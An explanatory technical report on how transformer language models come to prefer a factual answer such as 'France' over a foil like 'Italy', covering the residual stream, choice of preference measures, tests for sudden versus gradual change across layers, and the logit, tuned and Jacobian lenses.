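# Finding the layers where a language model comes to prefer its answer to a factual prompt

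## How a transformer completes a factual prompt

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a good model assigns a high probability to "France" and a low one to "Italy". Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a fixed series of steps called layers. Before the first layer, the model has only a separate code for each word of the prompt. After the last layer, it has a score for every word in its vocabulary, with "France" at or near the top. The aim is to find the layer at which the model comes to prefer "France" to "Italy", and the part of that layer that produces the preference.

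In this report, a model "prefers" one word to another when it gives the first a higher score. The term does not imply that the model has wishes or beliefs.

The location matters to people who want to correct a fact inside a model without retraining it, because they usually begin by looking for the layers that hold it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where a standard method located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. Location is also relevant to wrong answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of the tested facts when given the original passage, but failed to recall 25–33% of them under ordinary questioning without intermediate reasoning. A model that answers "Italy" may therefore lack the fact, or may hold it and fail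 to retrieve it. Anyone who explains a model's answer also needs to know that the explanation matches the computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an intuitive account can fit a model's outward behaviour and still misdescribe what happens inside.

### Subject, relation, answer and foil

A factual recall prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops just before the answer. Here the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is in the country of" and the answer is "France". Researchers often write the three as a triple, and many call the answer the "object" or the "attribute". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) includes this prompt among its examples, with the prefix "Fact:" added because it slightly improved performance.

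A foil is a plausible wrong answer, in this case "Italy". The term belongs to contrastive explanation, which asks why a model predicts one word instead of a particular other word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this approach to language models. The correct answer, "France", has to be grammatical after "of", a country, and the right country. "Italy" meets the first two conditions, so comparing the two words mostly isolates the third. A layer that raised every country's score by the same amount would not change the difference between "France" and "Italy", but it would raise the score of "France" relative to "yesterday".

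The choice of foil determines what the comparison tests. Chughtai and colleagues kept two lists of rivals for the Eiffel Tower prompt. One list had Pakistan, China and Sudan, which fit the relation because they are countries but don't fit the subject. The other had "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave", which are associated with the tower but aren't countries. Italy would fit on the first list, and a model that prefers "France" to "Italy" has made some use of the tower's name. Using "Paris" as the foil would show whether the model had made use of the word "country".

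### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the research on factual recall, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Answers can be split in the same way. If a model's vocabulary splits "Washington" after "Wash", a measurement of the next token covers only "Wash", and an analyst has to check that the foil does not start with the same fragment.

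The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position now has its own vector, and the layers change that vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

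Each layer adds to the stream twice, once through its attention layer and once through its MLP layer. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network" for the same thing.) Write x(l) for the state of the stream at one position after layer l, a(l) for the vector that the attention layer adds there, and m(l) for the vector that the MLP layer adds. Then

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

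where x(0) is the token's embedding. In a model with L layers, repeated use of this rule gives the final state as

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 48 layers, so its final state at any position is the sum of 97 vectors: the embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the number is 57. Because the state is a plain sum, an analyst can examine any single term, or the subtotal after any layer.

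It is easy to read too much into the sum, however, because each term depends on the state before it, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones. Terms can cancel, too. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later part of the model removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already there. A vector that strongly favours "France" halfway up the model may therefore leave little trace in the final layer.

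Models also differ in the order of the two additions. In GPT-2, the attention layer runs first, and the MLP layer takes x(l−1) + a(l) as its input. GPT-J runs the two in parallel, both on x(l−1). An analyst can therefore inspect an intermediate state within each layer of GPT-2, but GPT-J has no such state because no part of the model uses x(l−1) + a(l).

### What attention layers and MLP layers compute

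An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and its output a(l) is the sum of theirs. Every head copies information between positions, in three steps:

1. The head multiplies the state at the current position by one learned matrix to get a "query", and the state at each position it can draw on by another to get a "key". The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, gives that position a score.
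2. A softmax (a function explained below) turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. The head multiplies each of those states by a third matrix to get a "value", takes the weighted average of the values, and passes it through an output matrix. The result is the head's addition to the stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that these steps contain two separable operations. The queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form it arrives. A head at "of" might put nearly all its weight on "Tower" and still contribute nothing towards "France" if its value matrix extracts other information about the tower.

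An MLP layer applies the same calculation, with the same matrices, to each position separately. It multiplies the state at that position by a learned matrix, which usually produces a much longer vector, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

### From the final state to a probability

Three operations turn the final state into a prediction. The first is normalisation. The model subtracts from the vector the average of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; Llama 2 and other more recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Next the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, U, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one score per token. The logit for "France" is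 the dot product of the normalised state with the vector for "France", so it is high when the two point in similar directions. Last comes the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as

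p = softmax(U · norm(x(L)))

where p is the list of next-token probabilities. Putting an earlier state x(l) in place of x(L) gives the method known as the logit lens.

After the softmax, the ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. If the logit for "France" is 2 higher than the logit for "Italy", "France" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, regardless of the logits of the other 50,000 tokens. But the probability of "France" also depends on those other logits, so if a layer raises the logit for "Paris" and leaves the rest unchanged, "France" becomes less probable while its logit lead over "Italy" stays the same.

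Multiplication by U is linear, so multiplying U by a sum gives the same result as multiplying U by each term and adding the products. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each logit therefore splits into contributions from the individual heads, the MLP layers and the embedding. Normalisation complicates this, because the model divides by a number that depends on the whole state. Suppose a late layer adds a large vector that has nothing to do with either country. The divisor grows, and the gap between the logits for "France" and "Italy" shrinks, although nothing was added in favour of "Italy". Geva and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formulas as inessential to their analysis. Barez and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to treat the divisor for one fixed input as a constant that rescales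 every contribution equally. This is sound for dividing up a single final state, but comparing states from different layers needs more care because each has its own divisor.

### Why the last position matters

The model computes a final state at every position of the prompt, and each state predicts the next token. The state at "is" predicts what comes after "is", which the prompt already supplies. Only the state at the last position, the final "of", predicts the missing word. The model therefore comes to prefer "France" when the state at this last position comes to favour it.

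At the start, the last position contains no information about Paris, towers or France. Its x(0) is the embedding of "of", the same vector that "of" would have at the end of "She drank a cup of" (apart from a position embedding, which GPT-2 adds and some other models do not). The MLP layers alone cannot add this information, because each works only on the state at that one position. With the attention layers switched off, the model would predict much the same next word after every "of". Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Information about the subject has to come from other positions, and only attention moves information between positions.

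An attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, because a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore produce identical states at "Tower" in every layer, so what the model computes about the tower at that position cannot depend on the relation that follows. For the same reason, among the subject's tokens, only the last has access to the whole name.

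The architecture allows several ways for "France" to reach the last position. A head at "of" could copy information directly from "Tower", or an earlier head could copy it from "Tower" to "country" and a later one from "country" to "of". The copied vector might already favour "France", or it might only identify the Eiffel Tower, in which case an MLP layer at the last position would convert it into the name of a country. Finding out which of these a given model uses requires measurement.

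### Models that depart from the plain sum

Many refinements in current models change how the model computes a(l) and m(l), but the update formula stays the same because the model still adds both to one stream. For example, Llama 3 groups its attention heads so that several share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces single MLP layers with sets of smaller "experts", a few of which process each token.

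A few recent designs change the sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that keep several parallel streams at each position and mix them with learned matrices at every step. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the running total with a weighted sum of earlier outputs and computes new weights for each token. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released a smaller multi-stream model to study. They note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly. An analyst should check the model's design before using the formulas above.

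For a model with the plain sum, the opening question divides into two. The first is whether "France" pulls ahead of "Italy" suddenly, with a single layer supplying much of the final lead, or gradually over many layers. The second is which attention heads and MLP layers produce the change. Answering one does not answer the other, since a dozen heads may jointly produce a sudden jump at one layer, and a few components in different layers may produce a gradual increase.

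## Choosing a measure of preference and a test for sudden change

To find out whether a model comes to prefer "France" over "Italy" suddenly or gradually, an analyst needs a score for each word after every layer. The logit lens computes these scores by applying the model's output step to each intermediate state. The choice of which quantity to plot against depth matters because the same computation can look sudden on one scale and gradual on another.

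### Four measures of preference

Researchers mostly use four quantities. The logit difference is the answer's logit minus the foil's, here D(l) = logit of "France" − logit of "Italy" after layer l. Probability is the softmax output for "France", and log-probability is its natural logarithm. Rank is the position of "France" when the vocabulary is sorted from highest logit to lowest, starting at 1.

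The logit difference follows the additions to the residual stream most closely because, normalisation aside, logits are a linear function of the stream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) argues that this makes it a natural unit for transformers. One part of a model can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but adding 20 percentage points to a probability is harder because the gain depends on what all the other parts have added. The paper advises computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

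The logit difference still doesn't show how much probability the model gives to other words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, give an example from GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The logit difference of 3.1 looks like a clear preference, and "has" is 22 times as probable as "have", but nearly 98% of the probability is on other words.

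The difference between the logits of two words of the same kind also doesn't show how the model settled on that kind. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and found the parts of the model that choose between the names but not the parts that make it predict a name at all. Chughtai and colleagues instead subtract the average logit from the answer's logit, and compare the result with the same figure for the words on their two lists of rivals.

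The omission can cover a large part of the network. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on tasks with fixed answer options, such as A to D. The valid options usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later. A curve of the difference between two options would show only the later stage. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, it therefore helps to plot both "France" minus "Italy" and "France" minus the average of the whole vocabulary.

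The logit difference can also rise because the foil's logit falls, so the two logits are worth plotting separately. One compromise is to replace the single foil with a group. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares changes in the correct answer's logit with changes in the mean logit of all four options, which prevents one odd foil from determining the result.

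Rank doesn't measure how far apart the words' logits are. If "France" goes from 3 logits behind the leading word to 0.1 behind, with no other word in between, its rank stays at 2. A further gain of 0.2 then puts it first. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a measure like this can make one of many contributors look like the only one that matters, because it happened to push the answer over the threshold.

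### Why steady growth can look like a jump

An answer's probability can rise unevenly even when its logit rises steadily. Suppose that 50,000 other words all have a logit of 0, and that the answer's logit rises by 2 at each layer. The answer's probability is e^z / (e^z + 50,000), where z is its logit.

| Answer's logit, and its lead over every other word | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
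| 6 | 0.008 | −4.83 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.06 | −2.88 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.31 | −1.18 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.76 | −0.27 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 1 |

Four layers each add the same amount to the logit, but they raise the probability by about 5, 25, 46 and 20 percentage points in turn. The largest rise comes at the layer that takes the logit from 10 to 12. Within that step, at a logit of about 10.8, e^z passes 50,000 and the answer becomes more likely than all the other words combined. Someone who saw only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that this layer decides the answer.

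Log-probability distorts the pace in the opposite direction. It rises by almost 2 in the first step and by only 0.23 in the last, so the change looks nearly complete by then. Rank does not change, because the answer already has a higher logit than every other word when its logit is 6.

Near certainty, a large rise in logits can barely change the probability or log-probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 more logits but adds less than one percentage point to the probability and only 0.01 to the log-probability. A flat probability curve in the last layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers don't contribute to the answer.

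Measures disagree in the same way in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several measures for the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. Rank jumped at around layer 15 and probability at around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly.

The measure can also change which part of the prompt appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP outputs in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They also point out that a probability cannot fall below zero. If the answer starts at 3%, a component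 that works against the answer can lower its probability by at most 3 percentage points, so an analyst may overlook that component.

Probability and rank are still worth reporting alongside the main curve because they show which word the model would produce. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that probabilities help to compare models whose logits have different scales and to distinguish a change specific to the answer from one that affects the whole vocabulary.

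A jump in probability may be real. There is a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, because some researchers attribute the apparent suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work on the learning of facts in which sharp transitions persisted on a continuous measure. A jump in probability can be checked in the same way, by seeing whether it also appears in the logit difference.

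### Measuring how concentrated the rise is

The two logit-difference curves below are invented. Both are for an eight-layer model, start at 0 before the first layer, and end at 5.0, where "France" is about 148 times as probable as "Italy".

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (invented) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Ramp (invented) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

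A simple test divides the largest rise at any one layer by the total rise:

share = largest value of [D(l) − D(l−1)] / [D(L) − D(0)]

In the first curve, layer 6 adds 4.0 of the total rise of 5.0, or 80%. In the second, the largest rise at any one layer is 0.7, or 14%. Each layer would add 12.5% if all eight contributed equally, so the second curve rises almost evenly.

Every rising curve has a largest step, so finding one does not by itself show a sudden change. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) pick the layer with the largest average improvement in rank, but this rule would pick a layer even if the rise were gradual. A more informative measure is the largest step's share of the total rise, compared with the even share that each layer would contribute if the rise were spread equally. In a 12-layer model, a share of 10% is close to the even share of 8.3%. In a 48-layer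 model, it is almost five times the even share of 2.1%, although the other layers still supply 90% of the rise. There is no agreed cut-off, and an analyst should report both the largest step's share and the even share.

A jump may also span two neighbouring layers, in which case the test should count them together. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) did this with a different measure. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions whose answers recur, and recorded how tightly the states of questions with the same answer cluster, relative to the distance between answers. Two layer steps accounted for 16%–32% of the total rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5%–13% if the rise had been evenly spread. The change was more concentrated than an even spread, but most of it happened at other layers. Rana had located the two steps using a separate measure and separate questions, which avoids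 inflating their share by picking the largest steps after the fact.

The formula doesn't work for some curves. If the difference climbs from 0 to 8 and then falls to 5, a single step can exceed 100% of the net rise. Dividing by the sum of all the upward steps fixes this, provided the analyst also reports the later fall. If the curve ends close to where it began, the net rise is near zero and dividing by it gives a meaningless share.

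### A large step and a change of leader

People often confuse whether the change is concentrated in a few layers with whether it alters which word leads. In the invented step curve, "France" is already 0.1 ahead at layer 2, so the large rise at layer 6 only increases its lead.

Lowering both curves by 2.4 represents a model that starts with a bias towards "Italy". The step curve then goes from −1.9 to 2.1 at layer 6, so the large step also changes the leader. The ramp goes from −0.5 to 0.1 at layer 4, so "France" overtakes "Italy" through a rise of 0.6, no larger than most of the ramp's other rises. On a ramp, the layer where the lead changes depends on where the curve started, so that layer may have no special role. The shares stay at 80% and 14%, because lowering a whole curve does not change its steps.

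From here on, a change is decisive if one layer supplies a large share of the rise and the answer stays ahead of the foil afterwards. Both versions of the step curve meet this definition, but neither version of the ramp does. A ramp shows gradual redistribution, even though the answer may overtake the foil at a specific layer.

The words "stays ahead" matter because a word can take the lead at one layer and lose it at a later one. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the layer at which the correct next token first reached the top under a trained version of the logit lens, for 204,800 tokens of text in GPT-2 small. About 47% reached the top at some layer, but only 39% were there after the last layer, so at least 8% reached the top and then lost it. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) therefore uses the earliest layer from which the top word stays the same to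 the end. Gupta and colleagues recorded both the first and the final crossing of a rank threshold and found similar patterns.

### Why averages hide jumps

Averaging the curves of many prompts can hide sudden changes. Suppose we run eight prompts through the eight-layer model, and each prompt's curve jumps from 0 to 5 at a different layer. The mean curve then rises by 0.625 at every layer. The share of the total rise that occurs at the layer with the largest rise is 100% for each prompt but 12.5% for the mean curve.

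Averaging learning curves can make sudden changes look gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces psychologists' warnings about this back to the 1930s. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated the effect with 50 simulated learners. Each learner went from chance to near-perfect accuracy at once, but at a different time, so the averaged curve rose smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a related effect when training language models, where a smooth overall error curve hid abrupt changes in groups of similar examples.

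In the GPT-2 small data, tokens also first reached the top at different layers. The most common layer accounted for 6.2% of all tokens, or about 13% of those that ever reached the top, and each of the 12 layers accounted for at least 1.2% of all tokens. Prompts that share one relation may be more alike than these tokens of ordinary text, but an analyst cannot assume that, so the share-of-rise test has to run on each prompt separately. This gives one distribution of shares and another of the layers at which the largest steps occur.

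To summarize the curves, Smith and Ell align them at their jumps before averaging them. In their simulation, this recovered the sudden change. However, the method can exaggerate a jump because it selects low values just before the alignment point and high values just after it. They measured this bias by simulating 676 combinations of earlier and later accuracy, and found it negligible for the human data they studied.

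The danger is greater with layer curves if the analyst aligns each one at its largest step. Even the invented ramp would then show a small peak, 0.7 against a typical 0.6, and a more irregular ramp would show a bigger one. One safeguard is to pick the layer using one wording of a question and measure the step using another.

Single curves can be hard to classify too. A neuroscience study, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, tried to sort individual recordings into steps and ramps. About half fitted a step better, and about half fitted a ramp better. Language models are easier to analyze in one respect, because the same model gives essentially the same curve each time it processes the same prompt. Differences between prompts' curves therefore reflect real variety in shape, and 35% of the curves may be neither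 a clean step nor a ramp.

### Choosing prompts, answers and foils

A curve can show how a model comes to prefer the right answer only on prompts where the model does prefer it. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with matched subjects, and GPT-2 XL completed only 49.0% of them correctly, so a mean over the full set would mix roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. Gupta and colleagues kept only the prompts that their models answered correctly, while Chughtai and colleagues required only that the correct answer be among the ten highest logits. The stricter filter leaves a sample of easier facts, but the looser one includes prompts for which the model ranks another word first.

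One correct completion is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, because wording strongly affects the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested prompts containing a statement that contradicted what the model had memorised. Changing only the question template shifted the chance of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Ordinary factual prompts contain no such contradiction and may be more stable, but it is still sensible to try several wordings and keep their curves separate.

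The foil should be the same kind of word as the answer. CounterFact, a widely used collection of factual prompts, supplies a true and a false answer for each one. Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2* illustrates the format with "The capital of Spain is", where "Madrid" is true and "Paris" is false. Matching the kind of word does not remove every bias, because a model may favour "France" over "Italy" after any prompt about countries if "France" was more common in its training text.

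A second prompt with the answers reversed can correct for this. Let D be the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy" in both "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". Half the difference between the two curves,

½ [D for the Eiffel Tower − D for the Colosseum],

cancels any preference that the prompts share and leaves the part that depends on the landmark. It also starts at exactly 0, because both prompts end in "of" (in models that add position embeddings, they must also have the same number of tokens). The price is that a jump in the combined curve may come from either prompt, so the analyst still has to look at the two originals.

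Answers should be single tokens, and the check has to include the space before the word, which many vocabularies treat as part of the token. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, Gupta and colleagues found that single-token answers first appeared at around layer 15, while the first token of a longer answer appeared at around layer 25. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 20 and 25. Mixing the two types would therefore spread out the jumps because of answer length, whatever the facts being tested.

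Even when every answer is a single token, the form of the answer can affect how sudden the change looks. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Qwen3-4B the same multiple-choice questions with different labels. With the letters A to D, accuracy was 70% at the layer they had picked out and 72% at the end, compared with 57% and 77% with roman numerals.

If the correct answer never reaches the top, the next step is to see which word did. If it is "the", the prompt probably invites a different continuation, and rewording may solve the problem. The top word may also be another form of the right answer, such as "b" for "B". Aravindan and Kejriwal did not count such variants, and they list this as a limitation of their study. If the top word is another country, the model has answered wrongly. "France" may still finish ahead of "Italy", and the logit difference is still a valid comparison of the two, but the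 curve does not describe successful recall.

Wrong answers are worth analyzing separately, by measuring the model's preference for the word it gave instead of the correct one. Rana grouped questions by the model's answer, right or wrong, and so could study both in the same way. An analyst who leaves failures out of the main result should state how many there were. If the model recalled 100 facts and failed on another 900, for example, a jump in 60 of the 100 is a result about only a tenth of the prompts.

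## Reading a preference before the last layer

The curves in the previous section depend on the logit lens. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 online post about GPT-2.

### The logit lens step by step

For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the state x(l) at the last position, the final "of", after each layer l.
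2. Apply the model's final normalisation to x(l), including its learned scale and any learned shift.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix U, which gives one logit per token.
4. Subtract the logit for "Italy" from the logit for "France" to get D(l).

The lens computes logits(l) = U · norm(x(l)). The final state is x(l) plus everything the later layers add, so using this formula means assuming that they add nothing. After the last layer, this assumption is correct, so the lens must reproduce the model's own logits exactly. This is worth checking in the code, because some software returns the last state already normalised, and normalising it again gives wrong values.

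In nostalgebraist's plots for the 48-layer GPT-2, the guesses from the earliest layers were often nonsense or just a word of the right type, and they improved with depth. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the lens on puzzles about family relations in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, words such as "uncle" and "niece" began to take most of the probability about two-thirds of the way through the network.

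An extra reading partway through a layer separates the effect of the attention layer from that of the MLP layer. The analyst applies the lens to x(l−1), x(l−1) + a(l) and x(l). In the invented step curve, D rises from 0.5 to 4.5 at layer 6. If the middle reading is 3.7, the attention layer raised the lead by 3.2 and the MLP layer raised it by 0.8. The split is less certain in GPT-J, which has no such middle state, because the analyst could read x(l−1) + m(l) instead and may get slightly different shares.

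Part of a jump may also come from rescaling, because each layer's state is normalised by its own divisor. Recomputing the curve with the last layer's divisor at every layer shows how large that part is.

### Present in the state, but not readable

The model never applies its output step to an intermediate state, so it is not obvious that the logit lens should work. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gives two reasons why it might. Each layer adds to the stream, so the model can easily keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. A model could in principle compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then show nonsense even though all the information was still there.

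A state contains information about the answer if it differs between "France" prompts and "Italy" prompts in a way that later layers could use. The output step can read that information only if the difference lies along directions that U picks up. Ignoring normalisation, D depends on just one direction, the unembedding vector for "France" minus the one for "Italy". The states of the 48-layer GPT-2 have 1,600 dimensions, so most of what they contain has no effect on D.

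Suppose layer 3 writes the answer "France" in a direction at right angles to the output direction, and layer 6 copies it into the output direction. D stays near zero until layer 6 and then jumps. Layer 6 only changed the format of an answer that was already in the state, but the curve looks the same as if the model had worked out the country at layer 6.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found this gap in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. They gave it two-step prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's position, the logit lens typically placed the state among its top five words only from layer 22. But when the researchers replaced the "Texas" part of the vector with "California" at layer 21, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 such pairs, so it was already using the state before the logit lens showed it.

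Conversely, "Texas" was readable at the last position from about layer 23, but the same replacement there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. Barez and colleagues make the general point that decoding a word from a state shows at most that the information is recoverable, not that the model uses it.

A single curve is often not enough to tell which case applies. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 is given a sentence that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and then a second that stops after "Other times, when people say". The model correctly repeats "plasma", but at the last position the word's rank stays poor until the final layers. The word may have reached that position late, or it may have arrived earlier in a form that the unembedding matrix U does not decode as "plasma".

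The logit lens fails almost completely on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top predicted word was often the one the model had read at that position.

They also measured the lens's bias, its tendency to favour certain words whatever the text. For each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the model's own average output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

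Bias in the lens can create a false rise in D. If the lens favours "Italy" after almost any text at layer 10 and this bias has faded by layer 20, "France" rises relative to "Italy" without any new information about the tower. Taking half the difference between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum curves removes most of the false rise, because the bias affects both prompts, but it doesn't correct for a change of format.

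### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both problems. It inserts a learned matrix A(l) and a learned vector b(l) before the output step:

logits(l) = U · norm(A(l) · x(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) approximates what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A(l) converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

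Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final probabilities over a large body of text. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p_final(w) · log [p_final(w) / p_l(w)]

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, p_final is the model's output and p_l is the lens's output at layer l. The target is the model's own prediction and not the true next word, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

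Belrose and colleagues' lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They also checked that the lens relied on features that mattered to the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, erased each one from the model's state, and measured the change in the model's real output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This supports the lens as a whole, but does not show that any particular reading of "France" is correct.

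The training objective rewards A(l) and b(l) for giving the final answer, even if they do so through a computation that the model has not yet done. Suppose the last position at layer 10 holds only the identity of the Eiffel Tower, and the MLP at layer 20 turns that identity into "France". If the matrix for layer 10 mapped the tower straight to "France", the training error at that layer would fall, but the lens would show the answer ten layers before the model computes it.

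Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on prompts where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out an unstated intermediate word. On a prompt where the model reached "red" by way of "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. In the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its bias term b(l), which is the same for every input.

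Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to one from which the answer could be read directly, not what the state would become after more processing. The logit lens therefore tends to show an answer too late, when the state's format is wrong, and the tuned lens tends to show it too early.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens that is fitted to cause and effect instead of to the model's predictions. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final state would change if each number in an intermediate state changed slightly. The researchers computed this table for many positions in 1,000 texts, counting effects on the final state at the same position and at every later one, and averaged the results into one matrix J(l) per layer. The lens is then

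logits(l) = U · norm(J(l) · x(l))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens found the known intermediate words more often than the other two lenses on all six sets of test prompts. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on questions that chain two facts and large on some other sets, such as arithmetic and poetry. None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the network. The Jacobian lens began to show intermediate words at about 38% of the depth and the logit lens at about 62%. All three lenses agreed in the last few layers.

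The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depends on what the analyst wants to read. In the Dallas test, Zahedi and colleagues found the state at the city's position from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, 15 layers earlier than with the logit lens. For single-fact questions, however, the median layer at which the answer first appeared was 24 with the Jacobian lens and 25 with the logit lens. Consistent with this, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in another model, Minerva-7B, the two lenses disagreed mostly in the first third of the network.

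An independent re-implementation on GPT-2 did not reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the word that the model ranked first in its final output. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

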